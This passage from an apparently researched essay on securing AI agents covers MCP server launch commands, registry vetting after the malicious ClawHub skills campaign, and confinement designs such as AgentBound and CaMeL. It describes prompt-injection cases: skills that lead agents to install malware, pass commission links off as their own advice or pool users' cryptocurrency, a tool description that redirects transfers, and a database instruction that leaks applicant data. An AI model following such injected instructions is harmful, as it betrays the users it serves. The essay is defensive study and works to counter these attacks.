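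OX demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often people accept such an edit. Most users might refuse, though a prompt that hides the contents gives them no particular reason to. The MCP project's rule about showing the whole command would make an informed refusal possible. It would not help users who have stopped reading, and it might not help those who still read, because the project warns that attackers can write convoluted commands that appear legitimate.

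The support firm could avoid the problem by giving its assistant no way to edit the settings file. The firm probably adds a server only a few times a year, and an engineer can do that by hand. A programmer who tries new tools every day would find the same restriction much more annoying, which is partly why coding tools use prompts instead.

### What a safer default would look like, and what it would cost

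OX made two suggestions to Anthropic, both of which would still let developers start any server they liked. In the first, developers would list the permitted commands in advance and users would choose from the list. In the second, developers who wanted to run arbitrary commands would have to explicitly allow them with a flag in the code. According to flyingpenguin, OX also proposed a built-in filter against high-risk programs and "manifest-only execution", which would replace free text with a manifest file declaring what the library may start.

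The Flowise case counts against the built-in filter. Many local servers start through general-purpose programs that fetch and run other code. A filter that allowed those programs could fail as Flowise's did, but blocking them would break many legitimate set-ups. A manifest avoids this problem if it fixes the entire command, including the arguments, and only the person who runs the application can edit it.

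The flag is weaker protection. A developer in a hurry can set it and move on, and tutorials would soon include it in their sample code. But it addresses the maintainers' best argument, which is that the library can't determine where a command came from. The flag makes the application's developer, who does know, decide. The bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends a mandatory flag partly because auditors and automated checkers could easily search for it. The support firm could check for that setting before installing a harness, whereas now its engineers would have to trace every launch command back through the code.

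Either change would break working software. The library can't distinguish a command that a developer wrote into the program from one that a stranger typed, so it would have to refuse both unless the developer had used a manifest or set the flag. Every application that starts local servers would need an edit, including the great majority that may never have passed on a stranger's command. To ease the change, the maintainers could issue warnings for a few releases before the library began to refuse commands, but they would have to do this across ten official libraries in different programming languages. The support firm's harness rarely changes its launch commands, so updating it might take an afternoon. Products like LangFlow, which let users add their own servers, would have to either limit that choice or set the flag. If they set the flag, they would still need a login and a sandbox.

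OX also overstates how quickly a change in the official libraries would help. It claims that the change would instantly protect everyone downstream, but the harness's maintainers would first have to adopt the new library, and the support firm would then have to install the new harness. The slow patching that OX documented would delay both steps, and some developers would stay on the old version to avoid the broken set-ups. Still, installing a routine update is much easier than finding a security flaw and designing a fix, and new projects would have the protection from the start.

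The flag seems worth its drawbacks, and a manifest probably is too in applications with many users. A library that runs commands by default makes it easy for the application's developer never to consider where they came from, even though Anthropic and LangChain are right that only the developer can judge a command's origin.

Neither change would protect the support firm from harmful code in the file server the volunteer wrote. The firm could specify the launch command in a manifest, and the library could refuse every other command, but the program would still do whatever the volunteer had written. The firm needs evidence about the program itself to decide whether to run it.

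## The view that registries should vet what they distribute

The support firm found its skill in a public registry, and it may have found the volunteer's file server in one too. A registry is a catalogue or marketplace where people find and install components. If registry operators had examined the skill and the server before listing them, the firm and everyone else who installed them would have some of the evidence the firm now lacks.

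Anthropic makes the best case for vetting by registries in its filing to NIST, arguing that "curation by trusted parties" lets an ecosystem stay open without being dangerous. It advises users to test tools from outside its own reviewed directory in a sandbox before giving them access to real data. Authors can therefore publish without anyone's permission, and users who want an unreviewed tool accept the risk. Anthropic also asks NIST to define a reasonable vetting process for marketplace operators, which suggests that the industry has yet to agree on one.

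A registry's operator can also notice patterns that a deployer can't. An engineer who reads one skill with an odd installation step may think the author was careless. An operator who finds the same step in 300 skills from a few new accounts has found an attack, and can remove all of them before more people install them.

### What a registry can check before it lists a component

Registries usually start by checking the publisher's identity, often through a login at the code-hosting site GitHub. The login shows that the publisher controls an account, which the registry can later ban, but it doesn't show who the publisher is. A ban achieves little if a new account is easy to get. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that one marketplace accepted any GitHub account more than a week old.

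The operator can then check that the publisher owns the name on the listing. According to Model Context Protocol, only someone logged in to GitHub as "alice" can publish a server in the official MCP registry whose name begins with "io.github.alice", and a company can instead prove that it controls its web domain. This stops a stranger from publishing under the tracker vendor's domain, but not from registering a similar one. Singh, in *The State of MCP Registries*, says that look-alike names remain a problem for this reason. Flaws in the registry's software can also undermine the check. PolicyLayer's *MCP Registry OIDC Token Replay* describes one, since fixed, that let the operator of a rogue registry reuse publishers' login tokens to publish elsewhere in their names.

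A signature links the component to a publisher. The publisher computes it from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved exactly that file. A build record is a signed statement from the service that built the package, naming the source code and build steps it used. With a build record, the support firm could confirm that the volunteer's package came from the public code its engineers had read. Neither a signature nor a build record shows that the code is safe, since a malicious author can sign a malicious file and get an accurate build record for it. Build records also add little for a skill made only of prose, because the agent loads the same text that the author wrote.

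The next step is a code scan, which compares files with known malware and searches for suspicious patterns. It works best on attacks that have been seen before. Koi (2026), a company that sells software-security tools, examined two skills in which the author had hidden a single harmful line about 180 lines into otherwise working code. Scanners also can't open a password-protected archive or examine the code of a remote server.

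A person or a language model can also read a component's instructions and compare them with its purpose. In March 2026, ClawHub's *nvidia-nemoclaw* listing carried a "suspicious" flag because the skill's instructions called for an access key that the listing didn't declare. A mismatch like this may be an attack or just carelessness. The reviewer also can't know which other tools the agent will have. For example, a harmless instruction to attach the relevant log to an issue would leak the log if the agent used a public issue tracker.

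Finally, a reviewer can run the component with a test account, which is often the only way to learn how a remote server behaves. The run can show only that each tool did what its description promised with the inputs used that day. The harmful line that Koi found ran during ordinary searches, so a trial that recorded network connections would probably have exposed it. However, an author who expects a trial could write such code to stay inactive for the first month.

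### How three registries admit components

| Check | Official MCP registry | Anthropic's connectors directory | ClawHub, an open skills marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | GitHub login or control of a domain | Account of a paying organisation; verified contact details | GitHub account, more than a week old in early 2026 |
| Name | Tied to that account or domain | No proof of domain ownership, but the server's domain should match the service | Look-alike names got through in early 2026 |
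| Signature or build record | Fixed metadata for each version | None in the published criteria | Hash of each skill; a card stating its publisher and origin |
| Code scan | Left to package registries and other marketplaces | Automatic scan for compliance with policy | Three scanners |
| Instructions | Left to other marketplaces | Automatic scan against written rules | An AI agent weighs the scanners' findings and gives a verdict |
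| Trial run | None before listing | Every tool, for Verified connectors only | None described |

The official registry does little vetting by design. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes it as a store of metadata that points to packages held elsewhere and is meant for other marketplaces rather than for the applications that run agents. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells those who use the registry's data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove malware when they learn of it, but they won't remove a server because it has a security vulnerability. A removed entry stays readable with the status "deleted", and each marketplace that copied the entry has to act on that status. This division of work makes sense if someone downstream does the vetting. Package registries look for malicious code, though, and have no particular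 reason to check how a tool's description will affect a model.

Anthropic's directory has changed since the company described it in its filing. In April 2026, Anthropic still presented it as a place to find servers that the company had reviewed. Under the current rules, Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it with a Community label, which means nobody has reviewed it in depth. If software then rates a connector as highly useful, reviewers may test each of its tools and give it a Verified label. Anthropic warns that this label "isn't a security audit", although Anthropic's *Connectors directory* says the review covers security. Choosing which connectors to review by their usefulness makes sense for quality, but it can miss the ones that most need a security review. For example, an obscure connector that can read a company's whole mail archive might never reach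 a human reviewer.

The directory is also small. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 connectors in June 2026, while ClawHub had tens of thousands of skills.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, explains that OpenClaw can run commands, change files and use the network, so a bad skill can damage nearly the whole system unless the user sandboxes OpenClaw.

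On 1 February 2026, Koi reported that it had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. An OpenClaw agent did the audit, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to what appeared to be a single campaign. These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers, office tools and updaters, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's own command-line program. Their documentation looked professional but told users to install something else first, which was malware that stole passwords and other data.

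Two weeks later, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a marketplace of more than 10,700, just under 8%. The share fell because the marketplace had grown faster than the number of malicious skills found, and some of the 824 may already have been removed by then. Other counts differ, probably because the researchers counted different things on different days. According to Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, the security firm Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. VPN Central reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Koi also announced its own scanning tool in the post that gave its count. But every count is high enough to show that an open marketplace with almost no admission checks attracted attackers within weeks.

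These figures don't measure how many people the skills harmed. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a filing to NIST from a Washington think tank, states that anyone who downloaded one of the 824 skills had their system compromised. This claim goes beyond Koi's evidence, because in the main campaign a user also had to follow the false installation steps.

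ClawHub changed its admission process within days. In February, OpenClaw began packaging each skill in a fixed way, computing its hash and checking it against VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of that exact skill, a language model reads the whole package, starting with the instructions, and summarises what it does. ClawHub approves skills that the model rates benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

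In June, OpenClaw added an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. An AI agent now weighs the findings of three scanners, along with the publisher's history, before ClawHub publishes a skill. Each skill also gets a card showing who published it, where it came from and what it can do. ClawHub verifies this information instead of copying it from the publisher.

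### Why code scanners miss harmful instructions

OpenClaw acknowledged the limits of its February changes. A skill that tells an agent in ordinary language to do something harmful matches no virus signature, because the same sentence could be legitimate. "Send the log files to this address" might be the whole purpose of a backup skill. A reader can't judge that instruction from the text alone, without knowing whose address it is and what the user wanted.

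The main campaign on ClawHub exploited a simpler gap. The skill contained only instructions for downloading malware hosted elsewhere, so a scanner could examine every file in the package and find no malicious program.

OpenClaw's published results for 67,453 skills show how much the newer tools differ. For any two of its three scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. NVIDIA's scanner, the one built to read instructions, flagged almost half of all the skills. Yet it flagged only 14 of the 206 skills finally judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150. OpenClaw attributes these differences to each scanner covering a different kind of risk, and says a skill with wide powers isn't necessarily an attack.

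That is plausible, but the figures don't measure how accurate any of the scanners is. The AI agent that gives the final verdict sees VirusTotal's findings first, so its agreement with VirusTotal doesn't independently confirm them. Most of the 206 may also be conventional malware, in which case the results are weak evidence of how often ClawHub catches a skill that does harm through prose alone.

Unit 42 found a skill of that kind on ClawHub in the spring. It offered advice on brokers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to begin every answer by fetching a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and to use the links on that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The agent presented the sales pitch as its own advice, so the skill didn't need to break into the user's computer. The publisher could also change the list at any time without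 changing the skill, and no check at admission can catch those later changes.

### Agents that choose their own tools

An agent with several tools chooses between them largely by their names and descriptions. If a maintainer describes a search tool as the most reliable way to find anything, the model may use it when another tool would be better, and send it data it doesn't need. This can happen even if the maintainer wrote no malicious code and only meant to promote the tool.

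Anthropic (2026) sets unusually specific rules for tool descriptions in its directory. A description must state accurately and narrowly what a tool does and when to use it. It must not push Claude towards other software that the user didn't ask for, or interfere with Claude's use of other tools. The rules also forbid hidden or encoded instructions, directions to fetch further instructions from elsewhere, and product promotion. ClawHub's financial adviser would have broken several of these rules, though an automatic scan might not have detected this.

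Maintainers also have to label tools as read-only or as able to change or delete data. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time. A false read-only label would therefore remove a safeguard as well as mislead the model, which is probably one reason Anthropic rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing.

Vetting matters more when an agent finds and installs components itself, because no person reads the listing. Koi wrote its report in the voice of its OpenClaw agent, which it describes as regularly picking up new skills from ClawHub. The author of a skill writes both the description that leads the model to install it and the instructions that the model then follows. In another case from Unit 42, agents that had installed a skill followed its instructions to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, as part of a scheme to profit from the launch of a new token.

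Warnings are a poor defence because ClawHub's "suspicious" label leaves the skill available, and an agent may install it anyway. Blocking downloads works whether a person or an agent is installing the skill. Koi offers a skill that lets an agent check other skills against a list of known malicious ones. But by mid-February Koi had found fake security scanners among the malicious skills, so an agent looking for protection could install one of those instead.

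Claude can suggest any connector in Anthropic's directory during a conversation, including Community ones, but the user has to connect it and first sees a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth. The support firm can be stricter and switch off installation in the harness. It would lose almost nothing, because its assistant has no reason to acquire new skills while answering a customer.

### Volume and false assurance

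Critics doubt that any registry can vet items as fast as people publish them. Koi argues that manual review can't keep up once a marketplace has 2,000 skills, and OpenClaw now scans thousands of newly published items a day. Automated scanning handles known malware well, but ClawHub's process rated 25,504 of the 67,453 skills (about 38%) suspicious. That is too many to review by hand, and users who see warnings on more than a third of skills will probably learn to ignore them, as they do with permission prompts.

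A registry could have its reviewers check only components whose access could make a mistake harmful, such as those that handle passwords, run commands or send messages. That would be a better use of their time than testing the most popular components, but thousands of skills just below the operator's cutoff would still go unreviewed.

The more serious worry is that a label makes people careless. Between February and May 2026, with the new screening in place, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two used the same false installation step as the February campaign, and one of those had a verdict of "Pass". Another skill included a file padded to 22 megabytes, larger than many scanners will process, and VirusTotal rated it clean. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly disclosed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub removed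 all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its five cases can't show how often the screening fails. Its parent company also now sells Koi's product. The defence of scanning is that a check that stops most known malware is worth having even if some gets through. OpenClaw tells users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe, but a user who sees "Pass" beside a skill is likely to take it as approval. A registry would mislead fewer people if it listed the checks it had made and left out the overall verdict, as ClawHub's cards partly do. The delay over the padded skill is harder to excuse, because avoiding it required no new technology, only someone to act on a public report.

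### The power to refuse

A registry operator that can exclude malware can also exclude components for other reasons. Anthropic excludes connectors that transfer money, exist to generate images or video with AI, or carry advertisements. The ban on transfers has an obvious security purpose, but the ban on image and video generators is harder to explain as a security measure, and the developers of those generators have to accept the decision of a company that also sells the agent.

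Anthropic replies that listing is free, requires no negotiated agreement and follows one review process for everyone, with no preferred designation. The Verified label is in some tension with the promise of no preferred designation, since it gives a checkmark and some extra features to connectors that Anthropic's software has identified as useful. The stronger reply is that users can add any connector by its address, so an excluded developer can still reach customers. But that developer loses a place in the catalogue and in Claude's suggestions, which could provide most of a small developer's audience.

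That freedom is worth keeping, but it leaves users to judge unchecked tools on their own. Singh proposes smaller, vetted registries that draw on the official one, and the Model Context Protocol registry is designed to feed marketplaces of this kind. A large company could run one for its own staff. Even the support firm could use its inventory of approved tools as a small registry, and its reviewers would know what else the assistant can reach, which is information no public registry has.

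## The view that every component should be confined

Some researchers would build the whole agent on least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the access its task needs. Under this rule, the support firm could run the volunteer's file server even though nobody has vetted it, as long as the server's code can open only the product manuals and the current customer's log and cannot reach the internet. A malicious version would then find little to steal and could not send it out by itself.

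If the firm confines every component like this, the volunteer and the tracker vendor don't have to trust each other, and the firm doesn't have to trust either of them much. Nobody has to own all the parts or approve every update. The work should also grow slowly as the agent gains tools, since each new tool needs only one more set of limits, while the number of pairs of tools to test rises much faster.

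Supporters also doubt that a model can restrict its own access. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 attack cases in each of two set-ups. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose each step after seeing the last result, and 79.05% of the time when it planned ahead. Some newer models resist attacks much better, but a limit that the operating system enforces still applies if the firm changes models.

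### Least privilege before AI agents

In 1975, when many people often shared one computer, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the rule as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reply to NIST from the AI search company Perplexity, mentions two others that matter for agents. Complete mediation means the system checks every access, and psychological acceptability means people find the protection easy enough to use properly.

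Computer scientist Mark Miller took up a harder version of the problem in his 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*, which was how to let programs work together even when their authors are suspicious of one another. His approach uses capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a resource and give the holder the right to use it. A program that holds a capability for only one file can read that file but cannot reach any others. Two mutually suspicious programs can then cooperate by passing each other only the capabilities the job requires.

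Language models complicate confinement because any text in their context can change how they use their access. Designers therefore have to limit the effects text can have, as well as what code can access.

### AgentBound, a permission list for each server

Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to give MCP servers permissions similar to those Android gives phone apps. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that describes the server in English and lists the kinds of access it needs. These come from a fixed list that covers files, the operating system, the network, devices such as cameras, and a few other resources, such as the clipboard. The manifest for the volunteer's file server would need only one entry, for reading files.

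AgentBound turns that general entry into a specific permission when the harness starts the server. It asks the firm which folder the server may read, then starts the server in a container, an isolated environment on the same computer. The container begins with no access. AgentBound attaches the chosen folder as read-only and blocks all outside traffic, because the manifest doesn't list the network. A server that needs the internet can reach only the addresses on a permitted list. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run. The volunteer doesn't need to change any code.

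To test whether manifests are practical, the researchers had language models write them for 296 of the most popular MCP servers, using each server's code and documentation. About 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files. The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers for review, and about a quarter of the developers replied. Going by the paper's percentages, 17 developers accepted the manifest and four rejected it, which is apparently where its headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from. That sample is small, but a second check supports the result. Two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and their choices matched the generated ones on 787 of 816 entries. Most of the mismatches were permissions that the generated manifest had left out, so an error is more likely to break a feature than to allow too much access.

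The researchers first wrote a server that steals a login key, and it succeeded when it ran normally. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With file limits added, it couldn't read the key either. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight of the attacks, missed five, and stopped parts of one that combined several methods. AgentBound added at most about 400 milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent completes under these limits.

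One of the misses was a puppet attack, in which the description of a server that tells the time included an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool. The model had permission to use that tool, and the tool contacted only a permitted service, so nothing exceeded its limits.

The tests also assumed honest manifests. The researchers wrote some themselves and generated others from the harmless servers that the malicious ones were based on. A malicious maintainer could list the attacker's address in the manifest as one the server needs, and the firm would have to notice the entry. AgentBound also can't confine the tracker vendor's server, because it runs on the vendor's computers.

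### CaMeL, a plan that untrusted text cannot rewrite

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits how text can affect an agent's actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of having one model act and a separate model read untrusted content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a privileged model that sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program specifying which tools to call and in what order. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Software called an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

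At the support firm, a customer's report might go through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads a standing request from the firm, such as "find a known issue that matches the new report and post the workaround", and writes the program.
2. The interpreter fetches the customer's log through the file server and stores it as a variable. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the log and returns the error message, which the interpreter stores as another variable.
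4. The interpreter searches the tracker for that message, and the quarantined model drafts a comment from the results.
5. Before posting the comment, the interpreter checks the firm's policy on public posts.

The firm has to treat the customer's message as data here, because CaMeL trusts whatever the user requests. If the firm treated its customers as users, any of them could write the plan.

An instruction hidden in the log can't add a step to the program, but it could still corrupt the data, for instance by making the quarantined model put a private detail in the draft. CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one kind of label records where a value came from (its sources) and another records who may see it (its readers). A policy is a short Python function that examines a tool call, its arguments and their labels,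 then allows or refuses the call. One policy lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. The support firm could write one that refuses a public comment if any part of it came from text that the public may not read.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, after dividing each set of tools among several agents. Every model faced 949 attacks in each configuration. Giving every agent its own CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-4.1 improved the most, from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that attackers who adapt to a model have broken through every frontier model tested. The researchers had switched off all policies, so these results come from separating the plan from the data and not from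 the labels.

On another benchmark, of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had credited CaMeL with "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with policies on and no attacks. By their counts, CaMeL completed 49 tasks, failed at 22 and blocked 26. Stronger models would probably fail less often, since most such failures come from a poor plan. The 26 blocked tasks are more worrying, because a policy stopped roughly one legitimate request in four.

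CaMeL also protects the support firm better against its customers than against the maintainers of its components. The privileged model has to read tool descriptions to plan, so a poisoned description would still reach it, even though CaMeL shields it from the log. It also has to read the skill's instructions to use them, so malicious instructions there would reach it too. The firm could write its own tool descriptions and use only a reviewed copy of the skill, but then it would be relying on review again.

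### Agents as narrow services

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* warns against the "everything agent", which has many tools, broad permissions and loosely defined duties. It recommends building agents like microservices, small programs that each do one job in a larger system and communicate through fixed interfaces. Each agent should start with no permissions and receive only those its role requires, preferably for a single task. Code should decide when a person must approve an action, because an attacker could persuade a model not to ask. Microsoft reports no tests of this advice.

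The support firm could divide its assistant into a reader and a writer. The reader would open the log and the manuals and fill in a form with the software version, the error code and a short summary. The writer would see only the form and could post to the tracker but not open files. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) applies this design to email. One agent reads the messages and summarizes them in a fixed format, and a second agent, which can send mail, sees only the summary. However a message is worded, the first agent cannot send anything because it has no tool for doing so. The summary is the weaker point, since part of an attacker's instruction could survive in it.

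Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instead divides the path from a decision to its execution among four roles: a planner that proposes an action in a structured format, a policy gate that approves or refuses it, an executor that carries it out, and an auditor. Each approval works once and covers only the exact bytes that the executor will run, so nobody can substitute a different command after approval. On a benchmark of 313 cases, this arrangement reduced successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real implementation, the overall rate was nearly the same but many individual results differed. The figures are therefore better evidence that the arrangement helps overall than of which attacks the gate will stop.

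Dividing an agent also creates new places where one part has to trust another's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the database, another sent messages, and an orchestrator passed work between them. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The orchestrator inserted the summary, which included the instruction, into its message to the sending agent. The sending agent treated that message as its user's request, so its privileged model added the email to its plan.

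Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. They propose giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps all tool output out of instructions. With this change, no attack succeeded, but the average completion rate on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points. Confining each component is therefore not enough unless the labels stay attached to data as it passes between components.

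### Four properties of a confined agent

In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) try to define exactly what a confined agent should guarantee. They have not implemented or tested their framework, so its value is in the definitions.

They describe an agent's work as a trace τ, a sequence of states σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in which each step is one MCP operation. They group servers that share a trust policy into trust domains, written D. A label ℓ(x) records how restricted x is, and ⊑ means "may flow to", so public ⊑ private but not the reverse.

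| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | For every τ and i, if the step from σᵢ to σᵢ₊₁ calls tool t, then defᵢ(t) = def-approved(t) | Whenever the agent calls a tool, the tool's definition is the one the user approved |
| Data confinement | For data d moving from Dᵢ to Dⱼ, where i ≠ j: ℓ(d) ⊑ ℓ(Dⱼ), or someone has authorised declassify(d, Dⱼ) | Data never moves to a less restricted domain without explicit permission |
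| Bounded privilege | eff(σᵢ, a) ⊆ cap(a) ∩ ⋃ perm(t), taken over the tools t that agent a is using in σᵢ | An agent's actual access never exceeds what it was granted, or what its current tools declare |
| Context isolation | For servers sᵢ ≠ sⱼ: K(a, sᵢ) ∩ input(call to sⱼ) = ∅, unless a policy permits the transfer | What agent a has learned from one server does not enter its requests to another without permission |

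Suppose the support firm labels its manuals public and its customers' logs private. The tracker's public section can receive only public data. The firm has also written a rule that allows text from the manuals in tracker comments. The assistant now tries to post two comments, one quoting a workaround from a manual and the other a line from a different customer's log.

| Property | Quoting the manual | Quoting another customer's log |
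|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | Holds; neither tool's definition has changed | Holds; neither tool's definition has changed |
| Data confinement | Holds; public ⊑ public | Fails; private data may not flow to a public place, and nobody has authorised an exception |
| Bounded privilege | Holds; the assistant may read files and post comments | Holds if the firm let the assistant read the whole disk |
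| Context isolation | Holds; the firm's rule permits this transfer | Fails; no rule permits it |
| Result | Permitted | Refused |

Bounded privilege does not stop the leak, although Acharya and Gupta present it as a defence against attackers who chain harmless tools together. The formula combines the permissions of all the tools in use, and the combined set includes both reading a file and posting a comment. Their architecture has a separate rule for this problem, which specifies for each pair of tools whether one may follow the other.

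Context isolation has the opposite fault, because it blocks nearly everything useful unless someone writes an exception. The assistant has to search the tracker for an error message from a log, which moves information from one server to another. The error message also inherits the log's private label, even if it is only two harmless words. The firm would have to authorise that flow too, perhaps by letting through error codes on a fixed list.

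Enforcing these rules requires tracking data through the agent, and Acharya and Gupta call detailed tracking through a language model intractable. CaMeL avoids the problem by keeping the labels in the interpreter, outside the model. But the interpreter can still mislabel data. Suppose the program sets a report's priority to "normal" and changes it to "urgent" only if the log contains a certain word. When the word is absent, the interpreter may label "normal" as trusted, even though the value depended on the log. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits this flaw.

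### Who writes the rules

A server's maintainer is well placed to write its AgentBound manifest, since the maintainer knows what the code needs. But most of the developers who received a free draft didn't answer, so deployers can't count on them. The firm could generate manifests itself. Two full sets for the 296 servers cost $99.25 in language-model fees, or about 17 cents per manifest, but someone would still have to read the manifests.

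CaMeL's policies are harder to delegate because they depend on which data belongs to whom, and they also take work to write and maintain. For AgentDojo's four simulated settings, Nikolaou and colleagues compared their system with 28 CaMeL policies for tools that change something, plus rules for labelling the output of 46 other functions. The support firm has far fewer tools and might need only a page of rules. A company with hundreds of agents would need many more, and would have to revise them whenever a team changed how it worked.

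Li and colleagues make the same objection to detailed permissions in general, which they say are difficult to write, verify and maintain at scale. They suggest giving agents roles, as companies do with employees, and limiting the total risk an agent may take in its role. This would reduce the number of rules, but an agent in the "support assistant" role would have some access it doesn't need for a given customer.

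CaMeL's policies also can't require an action, such as answering every customer before the job ends, because they examine one call at a time and can only allow or refuse it. CaMeLoT can enforce such requirements because it checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states, and a program called a model checker searches every possible path through them for a violation. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

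The researchers tested seven rules from a security team's work, including one that every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans written for the test, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL could not easily express, so the result is weak evidence of how often a firm needs such rules.

The claim that confinement requires no central owner is therefore true of the components but not of the policy. Whoever owns the policy has to know the job and the data well enough to say which flows are legitimate, and in the support example only the firm can do that.

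### When a task needs broad access

Confinement works best when someone can say in advance what a task requires. That is difficult in software development, where a coding agent runs a command, reads the error, forms a new theory and opens files it had no reason to open before. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) argue in *Twin Agent* that designs such as CaMeL, which settle the plan before seeing any untrusted data, are poorly suited to this kind of work. Li and colleagues likewise consider it an unsolved problem to list every legitimate sequence of actions in an open-ended system.

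The evidence from CaMeL supports them. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of its failed tasks to plans that could not adapt to what the tools returned. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The program that called the agent continued anyway, because the planner had written every step before the data arrived. The support assistant would have trouble if a matching issue said to check a second log file. An ordinary agent would open the file, but CaMeL could do so only if the plan had allowed for it.

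Hu and colleagues propose a looser separation. Their Explore Agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions. It passes only a short hint about what to do next to a Safe Agent, which acts but can't read untrusted text. They report high completion rates and successful protection on software and office tasks. But the protection depends on their observation that attacks on the newest models need long passages of text, so a strict limit on hint length blocks most attacks. An attacker who finds a short attack that works would get through, whereas CaMeL's separation doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

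The firm can grant broad access under AgentBound, but the limits then protect very little. A server that can read the whole disk and contact any address can steal almost anything, even from inside a container. Narrower permissions need more frequent approval when the work keeps changing, because AgentBound requires new consent whenever a job uses a different folder. People may then approve these requests by habit, as they do with other prompts, in which case the design fails Saltzer and Schroeder's test of psychological acceptability. Li and colleagues propose that an agent request approval only when the estimated risk of an action exceeds a level set by the user, though this depends on a reliable estimate.

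Confinement doesn't always make an agent less useful. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) tested SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control, a set of rules the agent can't change. On a benchmark of 214 tasks with 52 tools, SEAgent was at least as accurate as an unconfined agent on tasks that used either one tool or three or more. However, the benchmark's tasks have known tools and clear goals, so confinement should do well on them. Answering routine bug reports is more like these tasks than like software development, so the support firm could probably accept the loss of usefulness, especially if employees handle the unusual cases.

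### Who has to cooperate

| Design | What the deployer does | Who else has to help |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | Starts local servers in containers; approves folders and addresses | Server maintainers, by supplying or checking manifests; the harness project, if it builds the containers in |
| CaMeL | Writes the policies; decides whose text counts as a request | The harness project, which has to replace its usual loop with a planner and an interpreter; tool maintainers, who have to document what their tools return |
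| Narrow agents | Divides the work; gives each agent its own permissions | The services behind the tools, which have to offer narrow permissions; maintainers of outside agents, who have to keep instructions and data apart |

AgentBound needs the least cooperation from other people. The support firm could adopt it for the file server this week without the volunteer's knowledge. CaMeL needs much more, because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before the tool has returned any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output to every tool in their tests. The firm could write these descriptions for two servers, but the vendor could change the tracker's output the next day and break the program.

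The two designs also cover different risks, and a careful firm would want both. A container around the file server stops the volunteer's code from sending files out, and CaMeL stops a sentence in a log from directing the tracker. Neither gives the firm control over what happens inside the vendor's server, so the firm depends on the vendor to refuse requests that go beyond what the firm has allowed. The vendor can do so only if it can tell which of the firm's agents sent a request and on whose authority.

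## The view that components should prove who they are and whose authority they carry

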